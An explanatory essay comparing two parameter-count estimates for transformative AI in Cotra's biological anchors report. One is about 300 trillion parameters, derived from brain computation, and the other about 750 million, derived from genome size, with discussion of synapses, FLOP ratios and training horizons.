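# How many parameters would transformative AI need? The neural network and genome anchor hypotheses compared

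## What is being estimated, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One step in the forecast was to estimate how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, such an AI model would have. Cotra (2020) gave two rival answers, which differ by a factor of 400,000. A model built like the neural networks of 2020, but large enough to do about as much computing as a human brain, would have about 300 trillion parameters. A model with one parameter for each byte of information in the human genome would have about 750 million.

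The gap matters because the number of parameters in a model affects how much data and computation it takes to create, and so when somebody could afford to create it.

### Parameters, FLOP and training

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. For example, it might take the start of a sentence and output a guess at the next word. Many of the multiplications use numbers stored in the network, called its parameters. Two networks with the same layout but different parameters behave differently, so one may tell cats from dogs while the other produces noise. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters, already twice the genome figure.

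A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes one forward pass for each token it produces. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Cotra writes large totals in shorthand, where 1e16 means a 1 followed by 16 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

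Developers find a neural network's parameters by training it rather than setting them by hand. Karnofsky describes this process as a massive amount of trial and error in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers. A network meant to recognise cats and dogs starts with random parameters. Its developers feed it a million labelled photographs, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people can run the network as often as they like.

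Training a model takes far more computation than running it. In *Biological Anchors: The Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that medium-sized computers can run GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but would take tens to hundreds of years to train it.

Older forecasts of human-level AI mostly left out the work of finding the right program. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power, projected the falling price of computers, and estimated when a machine that powerful would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, Cotra told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast in 2021. She thought those dates were too early because a computer that could run the program of a human brain is no use until someone finds that program.

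The hardware already existed when Cotra wrote. Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, studied the brain's computing power and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, is roughly 400 times as fast. Cotra set out to estimate the cost of finding the software, which in machine learning is done by training.

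Cotra also needed a way to compare how much computation models and brains use when they work at different speeds. She used the subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read about three or four words of non-technical text per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A 2022 visual summary of the report by the research organisation Epoch AI quotes her example of a model that uses 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. Such a model uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person.

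### Transformative AI and the purpose of the 2020 report

Open Philanthropy began using the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser later remarked in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. Cotra defined the term quantitatively, as AI that raises annual economic growth about tenfold, from about 3% to about 30%. The world economy would then double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

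This definition specifies the AI's effect but not what the software looks like inside. Cotra told Filan that this was deliberate, to keep arguments about whether the AI would be a single program, or whether it could love, out of a discussion about consequences. But the definition also leaves very little to calculate with, so the report forecasts something narrower, a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that would have the required effect if people ran many copies of it. Cotra pictured something close to a virtual worker who could do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a human. She thought this would be enough for a transformation, and probably a little more than necessary.

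The report mainly estimates the year in which an AI project could obtain enough computation to train such a model. Computation is a useful measure because it can be counted. It is also a plausible bottleneck, as Epoch AI points out, because many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. That year is only a proxy for the date of transformative AI. Several specialised models, combined with conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone can afford to train one general model. Transformative AI might also come later, if developers have the computation but lack the data or training environments.

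Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help decide how to spend its money. Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time, had written in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and Cotra's work was partly meant to check that claim. If the claim held up, the organisation would spend more on AI risk and could make specific bets, because it would probably know which institutions and types of model would matter. If transformative AI could not plausibly arrive in less than 30 years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better.

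Cotra circulated the report as a work in progress. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released it, she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux" and said she had received feedback since writing most of the text. Both parameter counts come from that draft, and the genome figure rests on what she calls a briefer investigation. The draft was still widely read. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges its premises impressively correct but its headline date, around 2050, about twenty years too late. That judgment relies on current opinion about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what people can do), which is a different target from a tenfold rise in growth.

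### Six hypotheses, two parameter counts

Cotra treats the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation went into "training" it. Because that question can be interpreted in several ways, she develops six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors. Four of them depend on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to learn whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time when the task is to predict the next word. It may take a ten-minute match in the strategy game StarCraft, and much of an animal's life under natural selection.

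- **Lifetime anchor:** training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, with an upward adjustment for the inefficiency of present methods.
- **Short-horizon neural network:** the model has roughly the running cost of a brain and the number of parameters normal for a network of that size, and its effective horizon is between one second and about 17 minutes.
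- **Medium-horizon neural network:** the model is the same, with a horizon between about 17 minutes and 1.7 weeks.
- **Long-horizon neural network:** the model is again the same, with a horizon between about 1.7 weeks and 32 years.
- **Genome anchor:** the model has the same running cost, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon between one and 32 years.
- **Evolution anchor:** training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

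For the lifetime and evolution anchors Cotra goes straight to a total. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. She then raises the central estimate a thousandfold, to 1e27, partly because artificial models need so much more experience than people do: GPT-3's training text amounts to around 100 human lifetimes of reading. (A further adjustment, for the fact that companies could already afford the lower end of the range and had produced nothing transformative, brings it to about 1e28.)

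To estimate evolution's total computation, she assumes that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the roughly 1e16 seconds since neurons appeared.

The size of the model appears in neither calculation. Cotra notes that developers could use the evolutionary total to train a gigantic model on an ordinary amount of data, a smaller model on far more data than usual, or a model that grows during training as animal brains grew over time. Her report therefore estimates how many parameters transformative AI needs only under the genome anchor and the three neural network variants. The three variants differ in horizon length but share one parameter count, so they form a single neural network hypothesis here.

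| | Neural network hypothesis | Genome anchor hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost (FLOP per subjective second) | about 1e16 | about 1e16 |
| Parameters | about 3e14 | about 7.5e8 |
| Basis of the parameter count | usual ratio of computation to parameters in the networks of 2020 | bytes in the human genome |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | about 30 | about 13 million |

The last row follows from dividing the first by the second. All these figures are the centres of wide probability distributions.

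Both hypotheses use biology to estimate the compute needed to run the model, so contrasting them as a neural estimate and a biological one is imprecise, though their names encourage it. Cotra starts from about 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain and adds one order of magnitude, on the view that the designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than natural ones. Both hypotheses also describe a model that developers would produce by training. Epoch AI remarks that the neural network anchors do not correspond to any biological process of training, and that they really estimate how much compute it would take to train a model as good as a brain.

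The disagreement is over how many parameters (learned numbers) a model needs if it performs 1e16 operations per subjective second. Under the neural network hypothesis, it needs hundreds of trillions, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses (connections between neurons). The genome anchor comes from the observation that evolution searched through small genomes that coded for large brains, rather than through large brains directly. Cotra considers whether human researchers could do something comparable.

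### From parameters to a date

Cotra first uses the number of parameters to estimate how much training data a network would need. A network with more parameters has more numbers to set and generally needs more examples to set them well. To estimate how quickly this need grows, she uses a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the records of earlier training runs. She uses the same law for both hypotheses.

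The amount of data helps determine how much computation training needs. Each example lasts as long as the effective horizon, and the model has to run for all of that time. The total is the computation the model uses per second multiplied by the seconds of experience it needs, so a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million attempts at a one-second task.

Cotra gets a date by comparing that total with what people could pay for. She projects cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets, and looks for the first year in which the budget covers the cost of training. Karnofsky put the cost of training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks where each attempt takes days to months of thought, at around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. The projected budgets reach $1 trillion and beyond,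 so cheaper hardware and better algorithms have to close most of the gap.

A smaller parameter count reduces training compute less than one might expect. Under the genome anchor, a model needs far fewer examples, but each example lasts years, and running the model for a subjective second takes the same amount of computation. Cotra's central estimate of training compute is higher for the genome anchor than for the short-horizon neural network, even though the genome anchor assumes 400,000 times fewer parameters.

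Her estimates of the computation needed for training span about 22 orders of magnitude. When Filan asked her which inputs were most important to get right, she put the brain's computing power first and the effective horizon length second, ahead of the parameter count.

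## How does the neural network hypothesis reach about 300 trillion parameters?

The neural network hypothesis starts from the computing power of the brain. Cotra begins with computation because it is easier to compare across designs, from hand-written programs to systems that are entirely learned. She then gets the number of parameters by a single division:

parameters = FLOP per subjective second ÷ (FLOP per parameter per forward pass × forward passes per second)

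The numerator, about 1e16, is ten times the brain's computation. The two numbers in the denominator describe the neural networks of 2020 running at human speed. Cotra offers the result as a default to use unless there is a specific reason to expect a different design.

### How much computing the brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods to arrive at the starting figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. He gives most weight to the method that estimates how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the signals between brain cells. A computer model that reproduces the signals each cell sends can ignore most of the chemistry inside the cell and still do what the brain does.

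Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which cross between cells at synapses. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and most estimates of the total number of synapses fall between 1e14 and 1e15.

The rate at which spikes reach a given synapse is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10, and these recordings may be biased towards more active cells. Carlsmith relies mainly on evidence about the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The research group AI Impacts puts the average between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith finds that reasonable but uses 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie treated even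 0.94 as an overestimate. Multiplying this range by the number of synapses gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

In the simplest model, each of those spikes raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synaptic weight, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith's high-end estimate is 100 FLOP per spike. That covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for anything else the simple model omits. The range for the whole brain is then 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

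A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take about as much compute as modelling the synapses, even though there are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons, because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not it fires. It takes about 1e13 FLOP/s with the simplest artificial neurons, about 1e15 with a popular model by Izhikevich, and about 1e17 with the classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which Carlsmith considers overkill. He thinks signalling and learning together plausibly take between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. His best guess is about 1e15, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

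The range spans four orders of magnitude, and the answer could lie outside it. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network used about 1e7 FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, the whole brain would need around 1e21 FLOP/s.

The estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith imagines applying his own method to a V100, a graphics chip with 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting spikes might overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way, if what matters happens at the level of groups of neurons. On balance, he finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive.

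Carlsmith's other methods provide rough checks. One starts with an image classifier that runs on about 1e10 FLOP/s. He guesses what share of the brain does comparable work and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to see as well as a person, then scales up. His middle guesses lead to 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, though he calls the inputs "very made-up". Another check uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on 20 watts, enough for at most about 7e21 erasures per second, and Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than that. He puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s below 10%.

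None of this is settled. Neuroscientists have had a map of all the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### The added factor of ten

Cotra calls the tenfold increase over the brain's computation relatively modest. The figure draws on comparisons between human technologies and their natural counterparts. For flight, the comparison might be how much power an engine or a bird produces for its weight. Evolution's designs tended to perform about ten times better, with many caveats. If AI designers are in the same position as other engineers, their models will need about ten times the brain's computation to do the same work.

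The tenfold figure comes from comparisons that did not adjust for the demands other than efficiency that shaped wings and muscles. Brains also evolved under other demands, since they had to fit in a skull, run on very little food and grow from a single cell. These demands are a reason to doubt the figure for brains only if they reduced the brain's computational efficiency more than other demands reduced the efficiency of wings and muscles.

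Carlsmith lists constraints on evolution that apply much less to engineers: the brain's volume, its energy supply, the size of the genome that encodes it, slow and unreliable components, and the inability to start again from scratch. He takes these as reasons a computer might need less computation than his brain estimates suggest. So both the direction and the size of the adjustment are open to dispute. The adjustment changes the final estimate in proportion, and without it the hypothesis would give about 3e13 parameters.

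### From computation to parameters

Carlsmith estimates only arithmetic, assuming that the computer has as much memory as it needs. A parameter count is a quantity of memory. For example, 3e14 parameters stored at 16 bits each would fill about 600 terabytes. To convert Carlsmith's estimate into a parameter count, Cotra needs to know how much arithmetic a network does with each parameter.

The amount of computation per parameter is nearly constant for networks of the same type. In a plain feedforward network, where signals pass once through a series of layers, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a network that does twice as much arithmetic has twice as many parameters. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, do much more arithmetic per parameter because they apply the same small set of parameters to every patch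 of a picture, but their ratio also stays about the same as they grow. Cotra puts typical architectures, including the transformers behind modern language models, between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass. Models above that range usually only process images, and she considers them poor guides to a transformative model.

The number of forward passes per second is up to whoever runs the model. Cotra asks how many it would take to keep up with a person and settles on 0.1 to 10. She has three grounds for this:

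- **Synapses:** if parameters are broadly like synapses, a model should use each one about as often as a synapse carries a spike, which is 0.1 to 2 times a second.
- **Language:** people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second.
- **Reaction time:** people take about 250 milliseconds to react, and fighter pilots and the best video game players closer to 100. If each pass produces one action, that means 4 to 10 passes per second.

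These rates apply to a model working at human speed. Training could run much faster, and under the long-horizon hypothesis it would need thousands of passes per second to finish in a reasonable time.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters.

The midpoint of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 1e15. Cotra goes lower because she expects researchers to raise the ratio where they can, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. She shifts her whole probability distribution for the compute needed to run the model down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. This moves the centre from 1e16 to about 3e14, which is about a third of the midpoint.

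She acknowledges that shifting the whole distribution by a fixed ratio is a simplification, and doing so hides some uncertainty. The ratio could be anywhere within four orders of magnitude, but the parameter distribution is exactly as wide as the distribution for running compute, as if the ratio were known to be 30. Multiplying Carlsmith's full range by ten and letting the ratio vary freely as well would give extremes of 1e11 and 1e19 parameters.

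The choice of 30 FLOP per parameter per second is also a little high for a language model. A model that does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter for each token, and handles three or four tokens a second, uses 6 to 8. At 1e16 FLOP per second, it would have between 1e15 and 2e15 parameters, four to five times Cotra's central figure.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) offers a shorter version of the calculation. It uses Carlsmith's range without the extra factor of ten, assumes that one forward pass performs a full second of brain computation, and allows about 10 FLOP per parameter per pass. This gives 1e12 to 1e16 parameters. It then roughly doubles these numbers, because reaching a given level of performance takes the least training compute when the model is somewhat larger than the smallest one that could reach it. The middle of the final range is about 2e14,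 which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement adds little support for that figure, since the estimate relies on Carlsmith for the brain and heavily on Cotra for the method.

### Why the answer is close to the number of synapses

Cotra's figure of 3e14 parameters lies in the middle of Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain. The synapse count was an input to the calculation, so this match doesn't independently confirm the figure. The table lists the inputs, with the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

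| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Brain FLOP per second | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 |
| FLOP per parameter per forward pass | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Forward passes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

The middle values for FLOP per spike and FLOP per parameter per pass are both 10, so they cancel in the division, leaving the number of synapses with three adjustments. Cotra multiplies by ten because artificial designs are less efficient. The division then removes a factor of about three, because the model makes one pass per second while a synapse carries only 0.3 spikes per second. Her preference for high ratios removes another factor of three. These two reductions almost exactly cancel the factor of ten, so the result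 is close to the synapse count.

The hypothesis in effect implies that a transformative model would have about one parameter for each synapse in a brain. This is right only if the model needs about as much computation as a brain, a parameter does roughly the work of a synapse, and the ratio of computation to parameters stays near its 2020 level.

### Does a transformative model need a brain's worth of computation?

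There is a good case that a neural network the size of the human brain would be large enough for transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that a network larger than the brain should in principle be able to do anything the brain can do. He was answering people who say that AI must be far off because nobody knows how to reproduce some of the brain's abilities, such as learning from very little data. Before the first aeroplanes, a sceptic could have argued in much the same way that powered flight was far off, because nobody understood how birds stayed up for so long without flapping. Yet a forecaster could have made decent predictions by comparing the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of birds. Kokotajlo adds that brains would look just as complicated as they do even if transformative AI required only a simple neural network ten times their size.

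The argument shows at most that some setting of the parameters would work in principle. Training still has to find that setting, and the argument doesn't rule out that a much smaller network would be enough.

Carlsmith compares his project to working out how many bricks it takes to build a bridge when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough. The minimum could be far lower, but nobody can tell how much lower by counting the bricks in one bridge.

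Cotra's central estimate is that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, with higher and lower requirements about equally likely. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* instead treats almost the same numbers as an upper bound on model size, and predicts that most tasks will need much less. It cites relatively small models that had already reached human-like performance at reading handwritten digits, classifying photographs and choosing a competent move in Go. However, those are narrow tasks, and a person uses only a small part of the brain for each.

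Defending the central estimate requires a reason to think that a much smaller model would fail, and the scaling laws suggest one. In the language models that researchers have measured, the performance of a network of a given size levels off however much data it sees, and further improvement requires more parameters. If the brain works in a similar way, it probably does some things that a far smaller network could not do as well. Some of its size may help it cope with noisy cells or save energy, but perhaps not several orders of magnitude. Each neuron also uses calories, so natural selection should tend to remove neurons that aren't useful. Carlsmith would find it very surprising if large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy were unnecessary. He reports that Paul Christiano, an adviser to both projects, expects the brain to perform at least some tasks close to as efficiently as possible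 while using most of its resources.

Even if all of that is right, the argument holds only if transformative AI depends on one of those demanding tasks. Cotra's virtual worker works remotely and doesn't need the fine motor control of a surgeon or calligrapher. The cerebellum, which is important for movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have reportedly had only mild intellectual difficulties.

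Leaving out parts of the brain would not lower the estimate much. The cerebellum accounts for only around 10% of the brain's mass and energy use, and perhaps a similarly small share of its synapses. Carlsmith doubts that omissions of this kind would change the estimate by an order of magnitude. If a transformative model can be far smaller than the neural network hypothesis implies, the more likely reason is that its algorithms are better than the brain's, which a synapse count cannot rule out.

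### Does a parameter do the work of a synapse?

Parameters partly resemble synapses. In simple models of the brain, a synapse has one adjustable number, its weight, that changes with experience. A parameter is also a single adjustable number, and it changes during training.

A parameter may hold more information than a synapse does. Carlsmith collects estimates ranging from a fraction of a bit to about 5 bits per synapse, while standard computer arithmetic uses 16 or 32 bits per number. The brain also seems to be redundant. One study found that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions, perhaps because each neuron is too noisy to be reliable on its own. Digital hardware does not have this problem, so one parameter might replace several or even many synapses.

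Other evidence suggests that one number per synapse is too few. Benna and Fusi model each synapse as several variables that change at different speeds, which may help explain how the brain can learn new things without overwriting old ones. Other researchers who tested a version of this idea added 30 variables to every synapse. If the brain needs these extra variables to learn, a model with one parameter per synapse might leave out part of what makes learning possible.

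Parameters and synapses also differ in how often they are used. An ordinary neural network uses all of its parameters in every forward pass. If a synapse carries between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, then at most 2.5% to 25% of synapses carry a spike in the quarter of a second that a person takes to react. A model that likewise used only a fraction of its parameters at a time would have more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic than Cotra's ratio implies.

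Together, these points could move the parameter count by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The brain's redundancy seems the strongest of them, because it is a reason to think the same function could run on far fewer parameters. Carlsmith writes that with more time he would have investigated it first.

### Will the ratio of computation to parameters stay the same?

Cotra calls the ratio a rough empirical relationship, and she gives an example of a system on each side of it.

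Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, was mostly a conventional program. It judged positions with a formula that weighed different advantages, such as a safe king against more space in the centre. The system set the weights by analysing thousands of master games, then applied the same weights to every position it examined. A program of this kind can do an enormous amount of computation with few learned numbers, because people write most of its instructions.

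GShard, a language model that Google researchers described in 2020, departs from the ratio in the other direction. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model uses one parameter in a hundred on each pass, with a multiplication and an addition for each, it performs 0.02 FLOP per parameter per pass, one-fiftieth of the bottom of Cotra's range. At one pass per second, a model of this type running on 1e16 FLOP would have 5e17 parameters.

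GShard is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than Deep Blue, which was not a neural network and could play only chess. GShard was a large language model from the same year as Cotra's report. It also shows that researchers do not always try to raise the ratio, although Cotra expected them to. Some add parameters because they can do so without adding computation to each pass. For models like this, 3e14 could refer to all of the parameters or only to those used for a given token, and the two counts may differ a hundredfold.

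The genome anchor requires a much larger departure from ordinary networks, toward more computation per parameter, as in Deep Blue. Its ratio of about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second is some 13,000 times the top of the range Cotra derived from ordinary networks.

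## How does the genome anchor hypothesis reach about 750 million parameters?

The genome anchor hypothesis bases its parameter count on the amount of information in human DNA, and Cotra allows one parameter for each byte. The neural network hypothesis instead bases its count on the amount of arithmetic a brain does. Both assume that the model uses about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

### Counting the bytes

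DNA is a long chain of chemical units called base pairs. *A genome owner's starter pack* (2023), a textbook introduction to human genetics, describes the genome as a physical device for storing and replicating biological information. Its capacity is easy to work out. Each position in the chain can take one of four values, written G, C, A and T, and it takes two bits to pick one value out of four (00, 01, 10 or 11). A byte is eight bits, so it can record four base pairs. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

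3e9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6e9 bits

6e9 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5e8 bytes

The human genome is about 750 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a CD. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the calculation uses one.

Cotra took the total from Wikipedia. She had not looked into the question, but her impression was that the total is not very uncertain and that "information in the genome" is a much clearer concept than the computing power of a brain. She seems to be right about the storage capacity, since a slightly more exact count of 3.1 billion base pairs gives 775 megabytes.

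It is less clear how much of that capacity is relevant to the brain. Only 1% to 2% of the human genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, but a lot of it is repetitive, and some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans. Counting only the protein-coding part would give about 10 million parameters. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that a more careful version would have to estimate what fraction of the genome shapes the relevant features of the brain, and how well human designs would compare with the genome.

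Matching parameters to bytes is also a convention. A parameter stored at 16 bits holds two bytes, so matching the genome bit for bit would take 3.75e8 parameters, while one parameter per base pair would take 3e9. These choices matter little next to the uncertainty Cotra assumes, about three orders of magnitude on either side. Her range runs from about 750,000 to 750 billion parameters, and its top is still 400 times smaller than the central figure of the neural network hypothesis.

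This range matches the uncertainty she had assumed about how much larger or smaller than a brain a transformative model would be, and she did not derive it from genetics. She also left the centre of the range at the raw byte count "for simplicity", although she had multiplied the brain's computation by ten to allow for less efficient human designs. The parameter range is still narrower than the one for the neural network hypothesis, because the length of the genome is known much more precisely than the brain's computing power, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

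### Small genomes that build large brains

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, because a brain with 3e14 synapses has about 400,000 of them for every byte of DNA. It can instead hold a set of rules for growing a brain, which apply in billions of places at once. These rules determine which kinds of cell to make, roughly where they go, what they tend to connect to, and how those connections change with experience.

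Natural selection therefore searches over genomes, not over the individual synapses of adult brains. A mutation changes a few letters of the genome, a brain grows from the altered instructions, and the animal leaves more or fewer descendants than its rivals. There are far fewer possible genomes than possible large brains.

The genome anchor hypothesis assumes that AI researchers could match evolution in this respect. They would train a few hundred million numbers, and those numbers would direct a computation as large as a brain's. (Some critics dispute that the genome is the right counterpart of a model's parameters at all, since much of what an adult knows comes from experience.)

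Genome size is also a poor predictor of brain size. Mice and humans have about the same number of base pairs, but a mouse has around 1e12 synapses and a person has at least 100 times as many. Taken literally, the hypothesis gives a mouse-like model and a human-like model the same number of parameters. The models would differ in the parameters' values and in how much computation the parameters direct.

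### Why the hypothesis needs long horizons

There is one genome anchor rather than three because it allows only long effective horizons, from about one to 32 subjective years, with an average of about five. Epoch AI explains in a footnote to its summary that the imagined training process has the same structure as evolution, and feedback on how good a genome is tends to be sparse, so short horizons would make little sense.

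The long horizon also depends on Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. A model that replaced workers across much of the economy would need to learn on the job. A model that sped up science would have to master a complicated field with very little help, because human researchers could not keep up with it.

The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, calculates which way to adjust each parameter, and it learns far less efficiently than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. After decades of use, the procedure had not dramatically improved in how much it learns from each example, and Cotra thought researchers were relatively unlikely to hand-write a learning algorithm nearly as efficient as human learning.

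Her alternative is meta-learning, in which a slow, hand-written procedure produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. She believes evolution did something similar. Bees, crows and octopuses can learn tricks their ancestors never needed, and people can train dogs in months to guide the blind or find explosives. She infers that over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection improved the machinery behind this learning, including the brain's layout, its systems of motivation and attention, and the rules by which synapses change.

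If so, the length of a generation roughly indicates how long it takes to tell whether one learner is better than another. Cotra estimates that the average generation over the relevant period lasted several months or years, and she uses that as a naive default for the horizon. Her range for the genome anchor starts at one year, so it leans towards the longer end of that estimate.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* disputes that horizons of years are necessary. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and a laboratory whose average employee leaves within a year can still produce valuable work. The post cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

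This objection is about the length of tasks, while the effective horizon measures how long it takes to judge a change to the model. An employee who stays for ten months still arrives with a capacity to learn that evolution took many whole lifetimes to refine. But while evolution had to wait for offspring, engineers could give two models the same unfamiliar job, watch for a few weeks, and keep the one that learned it faster. If that is a good enough test, the horizon could be 50 or 100 times shorter than five years, and the parameter count would stay the same.

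### Two readings of the hypothesis

Cotra distinguishes at least two ways to interpret the genome anchor, and they make very different claims about parameters.

On one reading of the genome anchor hypothesis, researchers starting in 2020 could design an architecture for a transformative model with only about 7.5e8 parameters within two to five years. The model would still run on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so each parameter would control about 13 million operations in that time. This is loosely like how a single gene can influence what happens in every cell of a certain type throughout the brain.

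On the training-mix reading, the model is an ordinary neural network, so nobody has to invent a genome-like architecture. The genome serves only to estimate how much of the model's training has to use long-horizon examples.

The training-mix reading is based on the fact that most tasks combine skills that play out over different lengths of time. In StarCraft, a player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. One match therefore gives a lot of practice at clicking quickly but only one chance to practice strategy. A transformative model would presumably also need many short training examples for skills such as producing grammatical sentences, and some very long ones for skills such as mastering a new profession.

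Training compute then depends heavily on the share of examples with long horizons. If 1% of the examples last five years each, the average over all examples is at least 18 days, however short the rest are. Cotra describes people who expect a share of 1% or 10%, and others who expect predicting what comes next to account for almost all of the training. In a simple model of a middle view, some fraction of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if that fraction is 20%, and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

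The size of the genome gives an estimate of the long-horizon share. The information evolution accumulated by selecting among whole lives had to pass from parents to children, mostly through DNA, so it had to fit into about 750 megabytes. Everything else in an adult's brain came from experience, where feedback often arrives much faster. On this view, the part of a model that needs years-long examples is only about as large as the genome, and the rest can learn from short ones.

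By a rough calculation, that share would be about one in 30,000. Under the scaling law that Cotra uses, the number of examples needed grows with the parameter count raised to the power 0.8, so a network with 7.5e8 parameters needs about 30,000 times fewer examples than one with 3e14. If the larger network needs only that smaller number of long examples, each lasting five years, the average example length over its whole training run is about an hour and a half. That falls within the range of the medium-horizon neural network hypothesis.

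So under the training-mix reading, the genome anchor and neural network hypotheses imply the same model size, an ordinary network that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has around 3e14 parameters. The 7.5e8 figure is the size of the portion of that network that needs long experience. The genome anchor gives a different estimate of how many parameters transformative AI would need only under the compact-model reading.

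### The objections to a compact model

Cotra is "quite skeptical" of the compact-model reading and gives three objections. The most basic is that such a model would be very unlike the networks researchers know how to build, which perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter in each forward pass. Researchers can build an ordinary network without understanding how brains work, because the network can learn most of what it needs in training. A model with hundreds of thousands of times fewer parameters would be closer to an ordinary program, such as Deep Blue, and researchers would have to supply whatever it could no longer learn in training.

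This problem is more serious if researchers would have to know a lot. Convolutional networks need fewer parameters because their designers used one simple fact about pictures, that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. A few more ideas of that kind might save many parameters. But convolutional networks save far less than the genome anchor requires, and nobody in 2020 could name the ideas that would save the rest.

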